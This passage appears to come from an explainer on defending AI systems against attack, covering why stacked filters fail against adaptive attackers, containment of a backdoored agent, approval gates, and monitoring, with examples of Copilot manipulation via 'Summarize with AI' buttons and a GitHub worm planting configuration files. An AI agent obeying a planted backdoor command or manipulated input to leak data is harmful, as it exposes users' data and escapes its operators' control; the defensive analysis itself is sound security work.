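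Adding more filters helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent. But an attacker looks for inputs that get past all three, so the misses coincide. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Containment limits what a model can do after it has failed. If an agent with a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted runs in an isolated environment without passwords or access to other machines, the attacker's command can do much less damage, whether or not anyone has detected the backdoor. Restrictions also make the agent less useful. For example, blocking it from sending messages stops it from leaking data by e-mail but also from answering its user's correspondence. Developers can keep the agent more useful by requiring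 a person's approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Approval is a weaker safeguard if people receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

Monitoring and response allow the defender to change the system after an attack. Microsoft describes AI assistants manipulated through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, and reports that several previously known manipulations of its Copilot assistant no longer work. It continues to change the protections as new techniques appear. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which the program updates while attackers are still learning to exploit it. This reduces the attacker's advantage of moving second if the defender notices the attack and can change the system quickly.

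The response to the planted configuration files shows that timing matters. GitHub disabled 73 of the repositories in a 105-second automated sweep, but the sweep came hours after the attacker had planted the files. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports that Microsoft restored the repositories after a review and notified a small number of customers who might already have downloaded the affected content.
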